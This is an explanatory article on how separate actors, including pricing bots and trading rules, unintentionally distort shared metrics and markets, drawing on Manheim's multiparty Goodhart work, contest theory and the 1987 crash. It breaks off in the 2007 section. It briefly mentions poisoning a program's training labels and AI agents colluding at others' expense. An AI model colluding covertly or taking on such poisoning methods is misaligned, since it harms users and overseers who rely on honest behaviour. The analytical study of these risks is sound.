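# How Many Separate Actors Unintentionally Distort Shared Metrics, Markets and AI Systems

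## What does it mean to steer a shared system by accident?

Accidental steering happens when several people, firms or computer programs act on the same market, score or algorithm and together push it somewhere that at least one of them did not foresee. The policy researcher David Manheim named this failure in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018; journal version 2019). Manheim wrote mainly about software, but the pattern is older and can occur wherever many parties both influence and rely on the same number.

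One of Manheim's examples is the price of a biology textbook. In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at UC Berkeley looked on Amazon for a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen worked out the cause by reloading the page every day, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

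Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, a rise of 26.8 percent a day that doubled the price roughly every three days. At that rate, a price of $134.97 passes $23.7 million after 51 rounds. The price peaked on April 18 at the figure in Eisen's title. Somebody then noticed, and on April 19 profnath's copy cost $106.23. Bordeebook's price soon fell to $134.97.

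Each formula makes sense on its own. Profnath probably had a copy and wanted to undercut its rivals slightly. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and needed a margin because it would have to buy the book elsewhere to fill an order. If the rival's price were fixed, either formula would immediately settle on a reasonable price. But when each seller bases its price on the other's, prices keep rising whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above 0.17 percent would have had this effect, though a smaller markup would have made prices rise more slowly. Neither seller could have discovered this by studying its own formula. Both stood to lose, since hardly anyone would pay millions for a textbook that others offer at $35.54.

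### Metrics, goals and gaming

A goal is what somebody wants, such as pupils who can read, stable prices or a book sold at a profit. A metric is a number that somebody uses to judge, pay, rank or control, and it stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "metric" only for measures that enter into a decision, so if nobody acts on a thermometer, its reading is a measure but not a metric. For bordeebook the metric was profnath's price, which stood in for the cost of getting the book.

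Gaming means raising a metric without a matching gain in the goal. It need not break any rule. A school that spends March on past exam papers is gaming its results, and so is a school that alters the answer sheets, though only the second is breaking the rules. Gaming is a very common cause of accidental steering, but accidental steering can happen without it, as the booksellers show.

The best-known statement about metrics under pressure came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this, but Goodhart noticed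 that the breakdown looked worst for the measure each country had chosen as its target. He told a conference in Sydney that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia dates the conference to July 1975 and the printed volume to 1976. Goodhart has since described the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

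Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article about audit in British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's own version is about a relationship between two quantities, which tends to break down when an authority uses one to steer the other. Strathern's is about the quality of a single measure and allows no exceptions. The difference matters in practice because a measure can stay accurate while the relationship behind it breaks down. A central bank can count the money correctly and still find that the count no longer predicts incomes. The popular version also leaves out Goodhart's observation that authorities like to show they have met their targets, and so may look away when they see the people they regulate manipulating the result.

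In 1976, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a law similar to Goodhart's. Campbell's law holds that the more weight a quantitative social indicator carries in decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures", and the more it tends "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This is a stronger claim than Goodhart's because it covers damage to the activity being measured as well as to the measure. Campbell's example was the achievement test, which is useful while teachers teach normally but loses its value once scores become the purpose of teaching. Manheim and Garrabrant think Campbell arguably has precedence, and versions of his law date back to 1969.

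Both laws describe one authority and the people it measures. Manheim set out to add what they leave out, which is how those people affect one another.

### Four ways a metric fails under pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant start with cases in which a single regulator uses a metric to select or act. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The regressional failure occurs when the metric equals the goal plus some random error, so choosing the highest scores also favors lucky errors. If knowledge and luck contribute equally to the spread of exam results, a pupil who scores 20 points above average is expected to be only 10 points above average in knowledge.

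The extremal failure occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it can tolerate, so the usual link between measured wind and storm damage fails at the speeds that matter most.

In the causal failure, the regulator's own action changes the relationship. For example, someone who chooses a site by its measured wind speed and then builds many windmills there will slow the wind.

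The adversarial failure needs another party with aims of its own, who responds to the metric. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras in order to collect it. (Manheim and Garrabrant are careful about the "supposedly".)

A forum commentary, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that the regressional failure is not Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some merit, because the lucky pupil has put no pressure on anything and the relationship between scores and knowledge is unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant nonetheless treat this failure as the most fundamental of the four, because it affects every inexact metric. The dispute matters little for shared systems, where the extremal and causal failures are the interesting ones because several parties can jointly reach a region, or disturb a cause, that each would have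 left alone.

Manheim's list for groups of actors is slightly different. It omits adversarial failure, because that already involves a second party, and splits extremal failure in two. In "model insufficiency", the actor's simplified model of the system omits a factor that becomes dominant at the extremes. In "regime change", the system itself behaves differently past some point. These two, together with regressional and causal failure, are the four ways an actor can fail alone.

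### Manheim's definition

In Manheim's paper, accidental steering occurs when multiple agents alter a system "in ways not anticipated by at least one agent" and so cause one of those four failures. An agent here is anything that pursues a goal, whether a person, a firm or a program. The party that suffers the failure does not, and perhaps could not, trigger it alone.

A wider condition covers every multi-agent failure in the paper. The agent must be able to do well in some circumstances, but its behaviour must harm its own outcome because of what others do. A case may or may not involve malice, and the system as a whole does not have to break.

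Manheim's requirement that an agent hurt itself excludes many cases of harm. If several factories prosper while polluting a river and making people downstream ill, none of the factories has failed in Manheim's sense, even if none foresaw the harm. The booksellers do meet the requirement. Each could have sold its copy if its rival's price had been fixed, but the rival's formula led it to price itself out of the market.

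Manheim first described the idea in a forum post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, which grew into the paper. The post put "accidental" in brackets and described one agent who alters a system in ways that another does not anticipate, with a failure "for the victim". The paper describes several agents, any or all of whom may lose.

Accidental steering is one of five modes of failure in the paper:

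| Mode | What happens | An example from Manheim |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several parties change a system in a way that at least one did not foresee, and pursuing a metric starts to harm the goal | Two booksellers' price formulas |
| Coordination failure | Parties with compatible goals get in each other's way | Scientists put so much effort into winning grants that research suffers |
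| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent exploits the gaps in a victim's picture of the system | Traders make real trades in order to lure others into buying or selling |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false data or hides true data | Traders post orders that they will quickly cancel |
| Goal co-option | An opponent controls the computer or the stored data on which a victim relies | An attacker changes the labels in a program's training data |

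The last three rows involve an opponent, which makes them easy to tell from accidental steering. Coordination failure is much harder to separate, because the parties to it may also fail to see the clash coming. The best available distinction is that in a coordination failure the parties waste effort by competing over something, whereas in accidental steering their actions add up and change how the system responds. Manheim does not apply this distinction strictly. The paper lists overfishing under accidental steering and, in the same sentence, calls it a type of coordination failure. The forum post said that the five categories should not overlap, but that its author was not sure they avoided it.

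### Four cases

Overfishing fits the definition only if the people fishing don't know that their combined catch is too large. Suppose four villages share a stock that will collapse if they land more than 350 tonnes a year between them. Each village sees plenty of fish in its own waters and lands 90 tonnes, so the total comes to 360 and the stock collapses. Manheim describes overfishing this way, with each group able to see its local fish but not the whole stock. If the villages knew the total and the limit and carried on, they would still be overfishing, but not by accident.

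A secret cartel does not steer a market by accident, because its members agree on a price, foresee the result and profit from it. It also falls outside Manheim's modes, which assume that the agents optimise "without any explicit coordination". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats such behaviour as collusion, which generally means secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense. Pricing software that keeps prices high without any agreement is harder to classify.

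Manheim classifies fake reviews as input spoofing, and for a single seller that is plainly right. The seller manufactures false evidence, which harms the rating system and its users. Now suppose a thousand sellers each buy ten fake reviews to move up a few places. None of them wants shoppers to stop trusting the ratings, because fake reviews only work if shoppers believe them. If shoppers do stop trusting the ratings, every seller has paid for a position in a ranking that no longer generates sales. Each seller spoofs the system deliberately, but their combined effect is accidental steering, so it would be a mistake to infer from a general collapse of trust that somebody planned it.

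The same pattern appears, without the fraud, when schools each teach a little to the test. Suppose a school gives up two weeks of ordinary lessons to practise exam technique and gains five points. If it is the only one, it rises in the league table. If every school does it and gains about the same, the rankings stay the same, every pupil has lost two weeks of teaching, and a score of 70 now means what 65 used to mean. Each school games the exam mildly and deliberately, but no head teacher set out to devalue it. As with the fish, whether this counts as accidental steering depends on what the head teachers knew. If even one of them expected few other schools to do the same, the definition applies. If all of them foresaw the inflation and drilled their pupils anyway for fear of falling behind, they were in an ordinary arms race.

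So intent has to be judged separately for each act and for the combined outcome. An investigator who finds a thousand small, deliberate manipulations has learned very little about whether anyone intended their combined effect.

### Is this the tragedy of the commons again?

When Manheim presented the paper on a forum for AI alignment researchers, a reader objected that political science, law and game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice) must already have dealt with such situations. The reader pointed out that overfishing happens even when everybody knows the consequences. Coordination failure looked to the reader like a large prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting but all do worse when all defect. Adversarial optimisation looked like the familiar difficulty of getting an employee or contractor to serve an employer's interests. Accidental steering was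 the only mode the reader had not met before, though the reader would not have been surprised to find earlier work on it.

Manheim conceded most of this, and replied that setting out the many connections to older research would take another paper. Manheim resisted more on game theory. Its usual models assume that the players know one another's objectives. A modeller can relax that assumption by giving each player a list of possible objectives with probabilities attached, but somebody has to write the list, and the true objective may not be on it. Neither bookseller seems to have had such a list. As far as anyone can tell, their software did not represent the other seller's formula at all.

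A numerical example shows how the tragedy of the commons differs. Suppose an extra tonne of fish earns one boat $1,000 and costs the whole fleet $2,000 in future catches. With 20 boats sharing the loss equally, that boat loses $100 and comes out $900 ahead. Every skipper can work this out, so telling them about the damage changes nothing. Only a quota, a tax or some other rule that alters what each boat gains will change what they do.

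The four villages are in a different position. A village that learns that the other three will land 270 tonnes has room for 80. If it takes 90 it wrecks its own future catch, so plain self-interest tells it to stop. Information can do the work that a quota does in the tragedy. (The villages may still quarrel over which of them should cut back, and real fisheries usually suffer from ignorance and selfishness at once. Manheim says that selfishness makes the dynamics more extreme.)

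The reader's objection is about half right. The collapse of shared resources is an old subject, and overfishing was a poor example of what is new here. But the tragedy of the commons depends on a conflict between private gain and common loss, and accidental steering can happen without one. In one of Manheim's toy models the agents are collaborating, and they fail because none can see what the others are adjusting. Closely related goals can even make the problem worse. What gets used up may also be harder to see than fish, since it can be the link between a number and what it stood for. Parties who steer by accident also haven't noticed that their actions conflict, and Manheim cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom for the point that people can coordinate over a common resource only if they anticipate or notice the conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism for dealing with it.

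Hammond and colleagues instead sort failures by what the agents want and by whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is a failure among agents with the same objective. Conflict is a failure among agents with different objectives, and includes any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for the others, such as the exhaustion of a common resource. Collusion is cooperation between agents that should compete. Under this scheme the four villages are in conflict, but if a single owner ran all four fleets for their joint profit, the same 360 tonnes would be a case of miscoordination. Manheim makes ignorance part of the definition, while Hammond and colleagues list it, as "information asymmetries", among seven risk factors that can contribute to failure.

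They call Manheim's paper the closest to their own, but add that over-optimisation explains only some of these risk factors. In one of their experiments, they trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. When the two models shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Both models had learned their rules properly and had the same goal of letting the ambulance through, so the failure did not come from pushing a metric too far.

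## How can sensible separate actions add up to a failure?

People who each do something harmless can cause harm together in at least four ways. Their actions can add up past a threshold. They can react to one another's reactions until a small disturbance becomes a large one. They can all spend money to overtake one another and finish in the order they started. They can also game a score by different amounts, until it no longer shows who is good. Each of these has a simple model, which also shows when the same behaviour does no harm.

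### Crossing a threshold that nobody can see

Manheim illustrates accidental steering with two small models. In Model 1.1, several actors push up a metric that tracks their goal only to a certain point. Write M for the metric, G for the goal and a for the point where the link between them reverses:

M = G while M ≤ a, and M = M(a) − G once M > a

M(a) is the metric's value at the turning point. No single actor can push the metric past a, but all of them together can. If a is 100, a metric of 90 goes with a goal value of 90, and a metric of 105 goes with a goal value of −5. From there, each additional point on the metric lowers the goal value by one.

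In Model 1.2, each actor has a variable of its own, x, and uses it as its metric. They all share one goal, which depends on the sum S of everybody's variables:

G = a + S while S ≤ T, and G = a − S once S > T

Here T is the threshold and a is a constant baseline. No actor can see the others' variables, so none knows S.

In an example with ten actors, a threshold of 100 and a baseline of 0, each actor starts with x = 9, so S and the goal are both 90. Each then finds a way to raise its own x to 10.5. If only one actor does this, S and the goal both rise to 91.5, so a trial by any one of them would succeed. If all ten do it, each actor's own metric improves by a sixth, but S rises to 105, which is above the threshold, and the goal drops to −105.

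A single move of 1.5 could not have crossed the threshold from 90. If the actors move one after another, the first six moves bring the total to 99 and the seventh crosses the threshold by bringing it to 100.5. An investigator looking for a culprit would identify the seventh mover, even though the other six had done the same thing. One actor also can't repair the damage by reversing its own move, since the total would still be 103.5. It would have to cut its x to 5.5, far below where it began, and it has no way of knowing that this would help.

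Manheim adds that this kind of pressure is hard to notice. Actors who don't coordinate will usually find it easier and more rewarding to work on factors that nobody else has touched, so their efforts spread over different parts of the system, where people are less likely to compare them.

Both models assume the collapse rather than derive it, because Manheim wrote a reversal of the goal into each formula. They show that actors can unknowingly cause a collapse if the system has a threshold, but they can't show that such thresholds are common or where to look for them. If the goal instead followed a smooth curve, G = 2S − S²/100, it would also peak at S = 100, but it would be 99 at S = 90 and 99.75 at S = 105, so the same ten moves would raise it slightly. Anyone who blames a failure on a threshold therefore needs separate evidence that the system has one, and Manheim notes that people often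 fail to identify such limits until something breaks.

The actors are safe if their individual maximums add up to no more than T. With ten actors, a cap of 10 each is enough, and no actor needs to see another's variable. The cap has to shrink as the group grows, because an eleventh actor at 10 would bring the total to 110.

### Reacting to one another's reactions

Feedback needs no cliff. It only needs people to respond to changes that other people have caused. Suppose that a price falls by 1 percent because of some outside news, and that firms respond to any fall by selling, which pushes the price down by a further fraction g of that fall. They then respond to the fall they have just caused, and so on. The total effect is

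shock × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …) = shock / (1 − g)

If K is the sum in brackets, multiplying it by g gives the same sum without its first term, 1. So gK = K − 1, and therefore K = 1/(1 − g). This holds only when g is between −1 and 1. Otherwise the terms do not shrink, and the sum does not approach a fixed value.

If each firm contributes 0.08 to g, one firm alone turns a fall of 1 percent into a fall of 1.09 percent, which hardly anyone would notice. Ten such firms bring g to 0.8 and turn the same fall into one of 5 percent.

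| Firms with this rule | g | Final fall after a 1 percent shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.09 percent |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.67 percent |
| 10 | 0.80 | 5 percent |
| 11 | 0.88 | 8.33 percent |
| 12 | 0.96 | 25 percent |
| 13 | 1.04 | no limit |

The first firm adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the fall and the twelfth adds almost 17 points, although both follow the same rule. A regulator who checked each firm's rule separately would probably approve all thirteen. With the two booksellers of 2011, the price was bound to keep rising from the start, because each round of repricing multiplied it by about 1.27.

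Feedback is harmless when g stays well below 1, which can happen because the reactions are weak or because they cancel out. If five of the ten firms buy on a fall with the same force as the other five sell, g is zero and the fall stays at 1 percent. The danger comes from firms reacting in the same direction, so the number of firms in a market is a poor guide to its safety.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated something close to g for a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They treated each price change as an event that might trigger others. If each event directly triggers n others on average, then n is also the share of all events that come from feedback. They put this share at about 30 percent in 1998 and above 70 percent from 2007. By the formula, one outside event led to about 1.4 price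 changes in total in 1998, counting itself, and to more than 3.3 from 2007. These figures count price changes of any size or direction, so they do not mean that falls became deeper. The estimates are also open to dispute, since *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), named after the type of model they used, notes a debate about how best to estimate n and how it has behaved over time.

Feedback can also come from overcorrection. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers to other roads, and the jam never forms. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied several forecasters who predict the same outcome and keep adjusting their models to the results. Their forecasts push the outcome the opposite way. If they all adjust slowly enough, they settle on forecasts that are stable and as accurate as possible. But for any fixed speed, however slow, there are settings in which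 adding forecasters eventually produces chaos. Tiny differences in where the forecasters start then grow so quickly that nobody can predict where they will end up. Piliouras and Yu call the number of forecasters a system can bear its "carrying capacity".

The proof covers only linear forecasts and one learning method, so nobody can use it to calculate a real market's capacity. But it does show that a forecaster can't judge alone whether it is being cautious enough, because the safe speed depends on how much influence all the other forecasters have.

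### Spending a lot to stay in place

Many metrics matter only because they rank people. A university has a fixed number of places and a search page has one top result, so a higher score helps only if it beats somebody else's.

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of such contests in 1980. There are n contestants and one prize worth V to each of them. Contestant i spends x, everybody together spends S, and i's chance of winning is its share of the spending, x/S. Its expected gain is

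V × x/S − x

Spending one more unit raises the chance of winning by about (S − x)/S². The contestant keeps adding to its spending until the extra chance is worth exactly what it costs, which happens when V(S − x)/S² = 1. If all the contestants are alike, S = nx and S − x = (n − 1)x. Putting these in gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, and so

x = (n − 1)V/n²

With ten contestants and a $100 prize, each spends $9 and the group spends $90. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, which is worth $10, so each comes out $1 ahead on average. If nobody had spent anything and the winner had been drawn by lot, each would have had the same chance and come out $10 ahead on average. But nobody does better by holding back alone. A contestant who spends nothing while the others spend $9 each has no chance of winning, and if nobody else spent anything, a contestant could win the prize by spending $1.

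Contestants who understand all this will still spend the 90, so the pure contest is an arms race and not accidental steering.

Real people do misjudge these contests, however. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 laboratory studies in which people played Tullock's game for money. In 28 of them, the players spent significantly more than the formula predicts, and the median excess was 72 percent. In one set of experiments that varied the size of the group, the excess was 30 percent with two players, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. Together, the four players spent more than the prize was worth, and the nine spent nearly three times its value.

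Sheremeta offers several explanations. Some people simply like winning. In one experiment more than 40 percent of the subjects paid to compete for a prize of zero. Confusion plays a part too, since people who choose almost at random will spend more if they have more to spend. When the formula predicted 22.5, subjects who had 60 to spend used 29.3 on average and subjects who had 40 used 21.0. (Richer subjects may also just care less about the money, as Sheremeta points out.)

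Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, re-examined the same 30 studies and again found that overspending grows with the number of players. After adding a measure of each country's ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity, they also found more overspending in contests that people played only once, so experience may reduce overspending a little. They warn that the data fall short of the usual standards for pooling studies.

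Nobody knows yet whether AI systems would make the same mistake. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, but none covers Tullock contests. In several other games, the models played closer to the theoretical prediction than people did. Even if they did the same in a Tullock contest, ten contestants who followed the theory exactly would together use up resources worth 90 percent of the prize.

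The 90 percent share depends on how the cost of effort rises. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives the share for contests in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If the cost rises with the square of effort, the waste halves, to 45 in this example. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses contests in which luck also affects the scores. The wasted share in these contests depends on the size of the prize, and very little is wasted if the prize is small enough. Contestants may also value the prize differently. A formula in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) implies that an eleventh contestant who values the prize at less than 90 would stay out. The other ten already spend 90 between them, so the newcomer's first dollar would buy a chance of winning worth less than a dollar.

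Competitive effort sometimes benefits others even when it leaves the competitors worse off. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) models applicants of differing skill who work to raise their scores for a limited number of places. It proves that in equilibrium everyone gets the same reward as if nobody had made any effort, so the applicants are worse off for having done the work. But the school prefers students with higher scores, and society also gains if the scores reflect something useful. A contest therefore does much less harm when applicants compete by learning to read than when they compete by practising exam technique.

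The candidates' effort can also show who is best. In the 2026 paper, Frankel and Kartik describe a tournament in which abler candidates find effort easier, so they put in more and the judge can tell them from the others. More competitors or fewer prizes increase the share that the candidates waste. A harder test doesn't change that share, because candidates adjust their effort until the burden is the same as before.

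### Gamers who make gaming more expensive for each other

People can also affect one another without competing for a rank. Suppose a university's admissions algorithm favours applicants whose parents own many books. One family can cheaply fill an attic with books it will never read, but if every family does this, the price of books goes up. Similarly, a few applicants may get away with falsely claiming to be top of their class, but if many do it, they will prompt an audit.

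Computer scientists use the term strategic classification for the study of how people alter their data to get a better result from a published algorithm that sorts them. Most of this research treats each person separately, but *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) includes the effect of each person's gaming on others. In its model, a person's payoff is the benefit of a better score, minus the effort or expense of altering the data, minus the harm from other people's gaming.

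They proved that if any two people harm each other equally, a single function describes the whole group's behaviour. Whenever somebody makes a change that improves their own payoff, the function rises by the same amount, so people who each look after themselves are all increasing the same function. If, in addition, the costs and harms grow at an increasing rate, the function has only one maximum, so there is exactly one stable outcome and a computer can find it efficiently. They also proved that, from enough examples, the university can learn an algorithm that performs nearly as well as possible once everyone has gamed it.

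Predictable gaming can still be bad for the people doing it. Suppose two loan applicants each inflate their figures by some amount z. Each gains 12z from the better score and loses z² to the effort of faking. Each also loses the square of their combined faking, because the bank becomes stricter with everybody. If they choose separately, both choose z = 2 and end up with 24 − 4 − 16 = 4. If they could agree to limit themselves to 1.2, each would end up with 7.2. Their separate choices lead to the top of the hill, but its height counts the harm between them only once, although both suffer it, so the top is not the best place for the group.

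Honest people may or may not suffer when others fake. In one version of the model that Hossain and colleagues describe, only those who fake have to fear the audit. In another, immigrants promise to settle in thinly populated areas to win points on an application. Many leave soon afterwards, but until then they drive up housing costs for those who intended to stay.

Hossain and colleagues also ran simulations on artificial data. Algorithms trained to expect gaming generally did better than those trained on honest data, though the gap narrowed as gaming became harder. The paper's guarantees require the university to know in advance how hard gaming is and how much the gamers hurt one another, which few universities do. The proofs also don't cover groups whose behavior could settle into more than one stable pattern.

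### When a score stops telling people apart

A contest can waste a fortune and still leave the best candidate on top. A score can also become useless at very little cost, if some people are better at gaming it than others. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe this with one equation:

x = η + mβγ

Everybody sees the score x. The user of the score wants to know η (eta), the score a person would get without gaming. People differ in their gaming ability, γ (gamma). The decision puts a weight β (beta) on the score, and m measures how easy the score is to manipulate in general. People game more when more depends on the score, so the product mβ measures the pressure on the score.

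If everyone is equally able to game a metric, the metric loses no information. For example, three sellers might have honest ratings of 70, 60 and 50. If each adds 10 points, the ratings become 80, 70 and 60. The order and the gaps stay the same, and a shopper who knows about the inflation can subtract it. If the sellers instead add 0, 5 and 25 points, the average gain is still 10, but the ratings become 70, 65 and 75, and the worst seller ranks first.

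To find out how much information survives, compare how widely the scores vary with how much of that variation comes from η. When η and γ are uncorrelated, their variances simply add up:

Var(x) = Var(η) + (mβ)² Var(γ)

The share of the variation in scores that still reflects η is therefore

Var(η) / (Var(η) + (mβ)² Var(γ))

If η and γ have equal variance, the share is 1/(1 + (mβ)²), which is 100 percent when mβ is 0, 50 percent when it is 1 and 20 percent when it is 2. If everyone has the same gaming ability, Var(γ) is zero and the share stays at 100 percent however hard they game.

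The result changes if gaming ability goes together with quality. For exams, Frankel and Kartik expect the correlation to be positive, since pupils from richer homes tend to have both better schooling and more help with test technique. For fake reviews they think it may well be negative, because unscrupulous sellers probably also cut corners on their products. Their formulas give the following shares when η and γ vary equally:

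| Pressure on the score (mβ) | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| 1 | 50 percent | 75 percent | 25 percent |
| 2 | 20 percent | 57 percent | 0 percent |

In the bottom right corner, the ratings give no information about quality. With still more pressure, a high rating becomes a sign of a bad seller.

The people who use a score can together ruin it in the same way. Frankel and Kartik model a single user, but it is easy to add more. Suppose ten lenders use the same credit score, each gives it a weight of 0.2, and m is 1. If only one lender used the score, mβ would be 0.2 and 96 percent of the variation would still reflect η. But a borrower who improves the score gains with all ten lenders at once, so the weights add up to 2 and the share drops to 20 percent. Each lender has acted reasonably. As Frankel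 and Kartik point out, a lender that relied on the score less would be at a disadvantage to its competitors, and the other nine would still create nearly all of the incentive to improve the score. By contrast, a single user with enough influence can protect a score by giving it less weight, and there is a best weight to choose.

### Telling the four apart

A sudden collapse could come from a threshold or from strong feedback. Comparing small shocks with large ones is one way to tell which. Under feedback, halving a shock of any size halves its effect. Near a threshold, shocks have their usual effect until the total passes T, and then the next small one has a huge effect. Checking what happens when an actor leaves also helps. If one of the ten firms in the feedback example drops its rule, g falls to 0.72 and a 1 percent shock ends in a fall of 3.6 percent instead of 5 percent. In the threshold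 example, ten actors at 9 are safe, and so are nine, and one departure changes the goal only by that actor's own contribution.

Feedback also has measurable effects in quiet times. If price changes arrived independently at a steady rate, the variance of the hourly count would equal its average. Feedback makes them come in bursts, so the variance is larger, as *Hawkes processes in finance* explains. For counts over long periods, the variance is 1/(1 − g)² times the average, or 25 times when g is 0.8. But outside news can also come in bursts, so an observer without a record of it may mistake its effects for feedback.

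Contests and lost information are harder to see because nothing breaks. In both cases, the average score may rise while the goal stays where it was. The two can be told apart by measuring the goal again with an unrewarded test, which nobody has a reason to game. If the score and the test rank people the same way while people put more and more effort or money into their scores, they are in a contest. If the rankings increasingly disagree, the score is losing information, even if gaming it takes very little effort or money.

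Sensible separate actions often do harm in two ways, by wasting effort and by making a shared measure less accurate. When all schools teach to the test and the drills help them equally, pupils lose other lessons but the schools' ranking stays the same. If richer schools can afford better drills, the league table also becomes less accurate.

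## How have traders following similar rules caused crashes that none intended?

Stock markets provide some of the best records of separate actors harming one another through a shared price, because regulators can collect every large firm's trades after a crash. The American crashes of 1987, 2007 and 2010 all involved feedback between traders following similar rules, though people still disagree about how much of each fall those rules caused.

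### October 1987: everyone insured by selling

Portfolio insurance was a trading rule, not an insurance policy. A pension fund hired a firm whose computer model calculated how much of the fund to hold in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. The firm sold when prices fell and bought when they rose, so that the fund would be mostly in cash before its losses became serious. Most of these firms traded S&P 500 futures, contracts that gain or lose value with the index, because they were quicker and cheaper to trade than shares.

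Portfolio insurance was a sensible precaution for one fund. But by October 1987 such strategies covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up to investigate the crash. The total had more than quadrupled during the year. Under a typical model, a fund had to sell over 20 percent of its portfolio after a 10 percent fall in the market. Fund managers had also typically bought more shares than before, because they expected the insurance to get them out of the market in time.

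The fall began with two pieces of news on the morning of Wednesday, October 14. The government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than the markets expected, and interest rates jumped. Members of Congress also moved to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers, and the shares of takeover targets dropped. Portfolio insurers sold futures worth about $530 million that day, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. Their selling pushed futures below the price of the underlying shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, bought the futures and sold the shares, which spread the fall to the stock exchange. As share prices fell, the insurers had to sell more.

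By Friday evening the market was down about 10 percent. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could guess that the insurers would sell more, so they sold first and hoped to buy back at lower prices. On Monday, October 19, the insurers sold another $4 billion of futures, and three of them also sold nearly $2 billion of shares. In the afternoon the stock exchange's order system slowed down so much that many arbitrageurs gave up, and the futures market lost some of its main buyers. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent that day and the futures fell 29 percent.

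The insurers had still sold far less than their models required. The trader at the largest, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, warned that placing every order would send the futures market to zero, and was advised to hold back. Hayne Leland, a co-founder of the firm, recounts this in Foresight's *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*, a 2011 review for the British government.

Leland also points out that, in a textbook model, the insurers' sales were too small to explain the crash. They sold about $6 billion that day, or less than 0.2 percent of a market worth $3.5 trillion. In the model, investors know roughly what shares are worth and buy eagerly when they get cheaper, so a sale of that size should lower prices by about 0.01 percent. The actual fall was more than a thousand times larger.

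Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, offered an explanation. Most investors have no private information about what shares are worth, so they treat the price as evidence. When it falls, they suspect that others have learned bad news, and they don't rush to buy. In the paper's worked example, informed investors hold only 2 percent of the market, market-makers who can partly recognise forced sales hold another 0.5 percent, and everyone else relies on the price. Each fall also brings more selling from the insurers. Once a lower price attracts more selling than buying, no price near the old one can balance the market, and the price drops suddenly to a much lower level. Manheim's models had to assume a threshold, but Gennotte and Leland derive one from what investors do and don't know.

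The same sales would have moved the price almost 99 percent less if buyers had known that they were forced. As a real example, Leland points to the Japanese government, which a year later sold over $24 billion of shares in the telephone company Nippon T&T in a single day, with a negligible effect on the price. Everybody knew who was selling and why. (A planned privatisation is much less frightening than a crash, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

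This resembles the case of the four fishing villages, except that there, knowing the total catch would have been enough to prevent the collapse. In 1987 a few traders understood that the portfolio insurers had to sell, and they made the fall worse by selling first. The information would have helped only if it had also reached people with money to buy.

*Underestimation of Portfolio Insurance and the Crash of October 1987* (Jacklin, Kleidon and Pfleiderer, 1992) applies the same reasoning to the months before the crash. Portfolio insurers buy when prices rise. If other investors mistook those purchases for a sign of good news, they would have bid prices too high, and prices would have fallen once the market learned how much of the buying was automatic.

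### August 2007: the funds with the same list

Many hedge funds that chose shares by computer had designed their portfolios to survive a falling market. A market-neutral fund buys shares it expects to do well and "shorts" an equal value of shares it expects to do badly. Shorting means borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the whole market falls, the fund's losses on the first group and its gains on the second should roughly cancel out.

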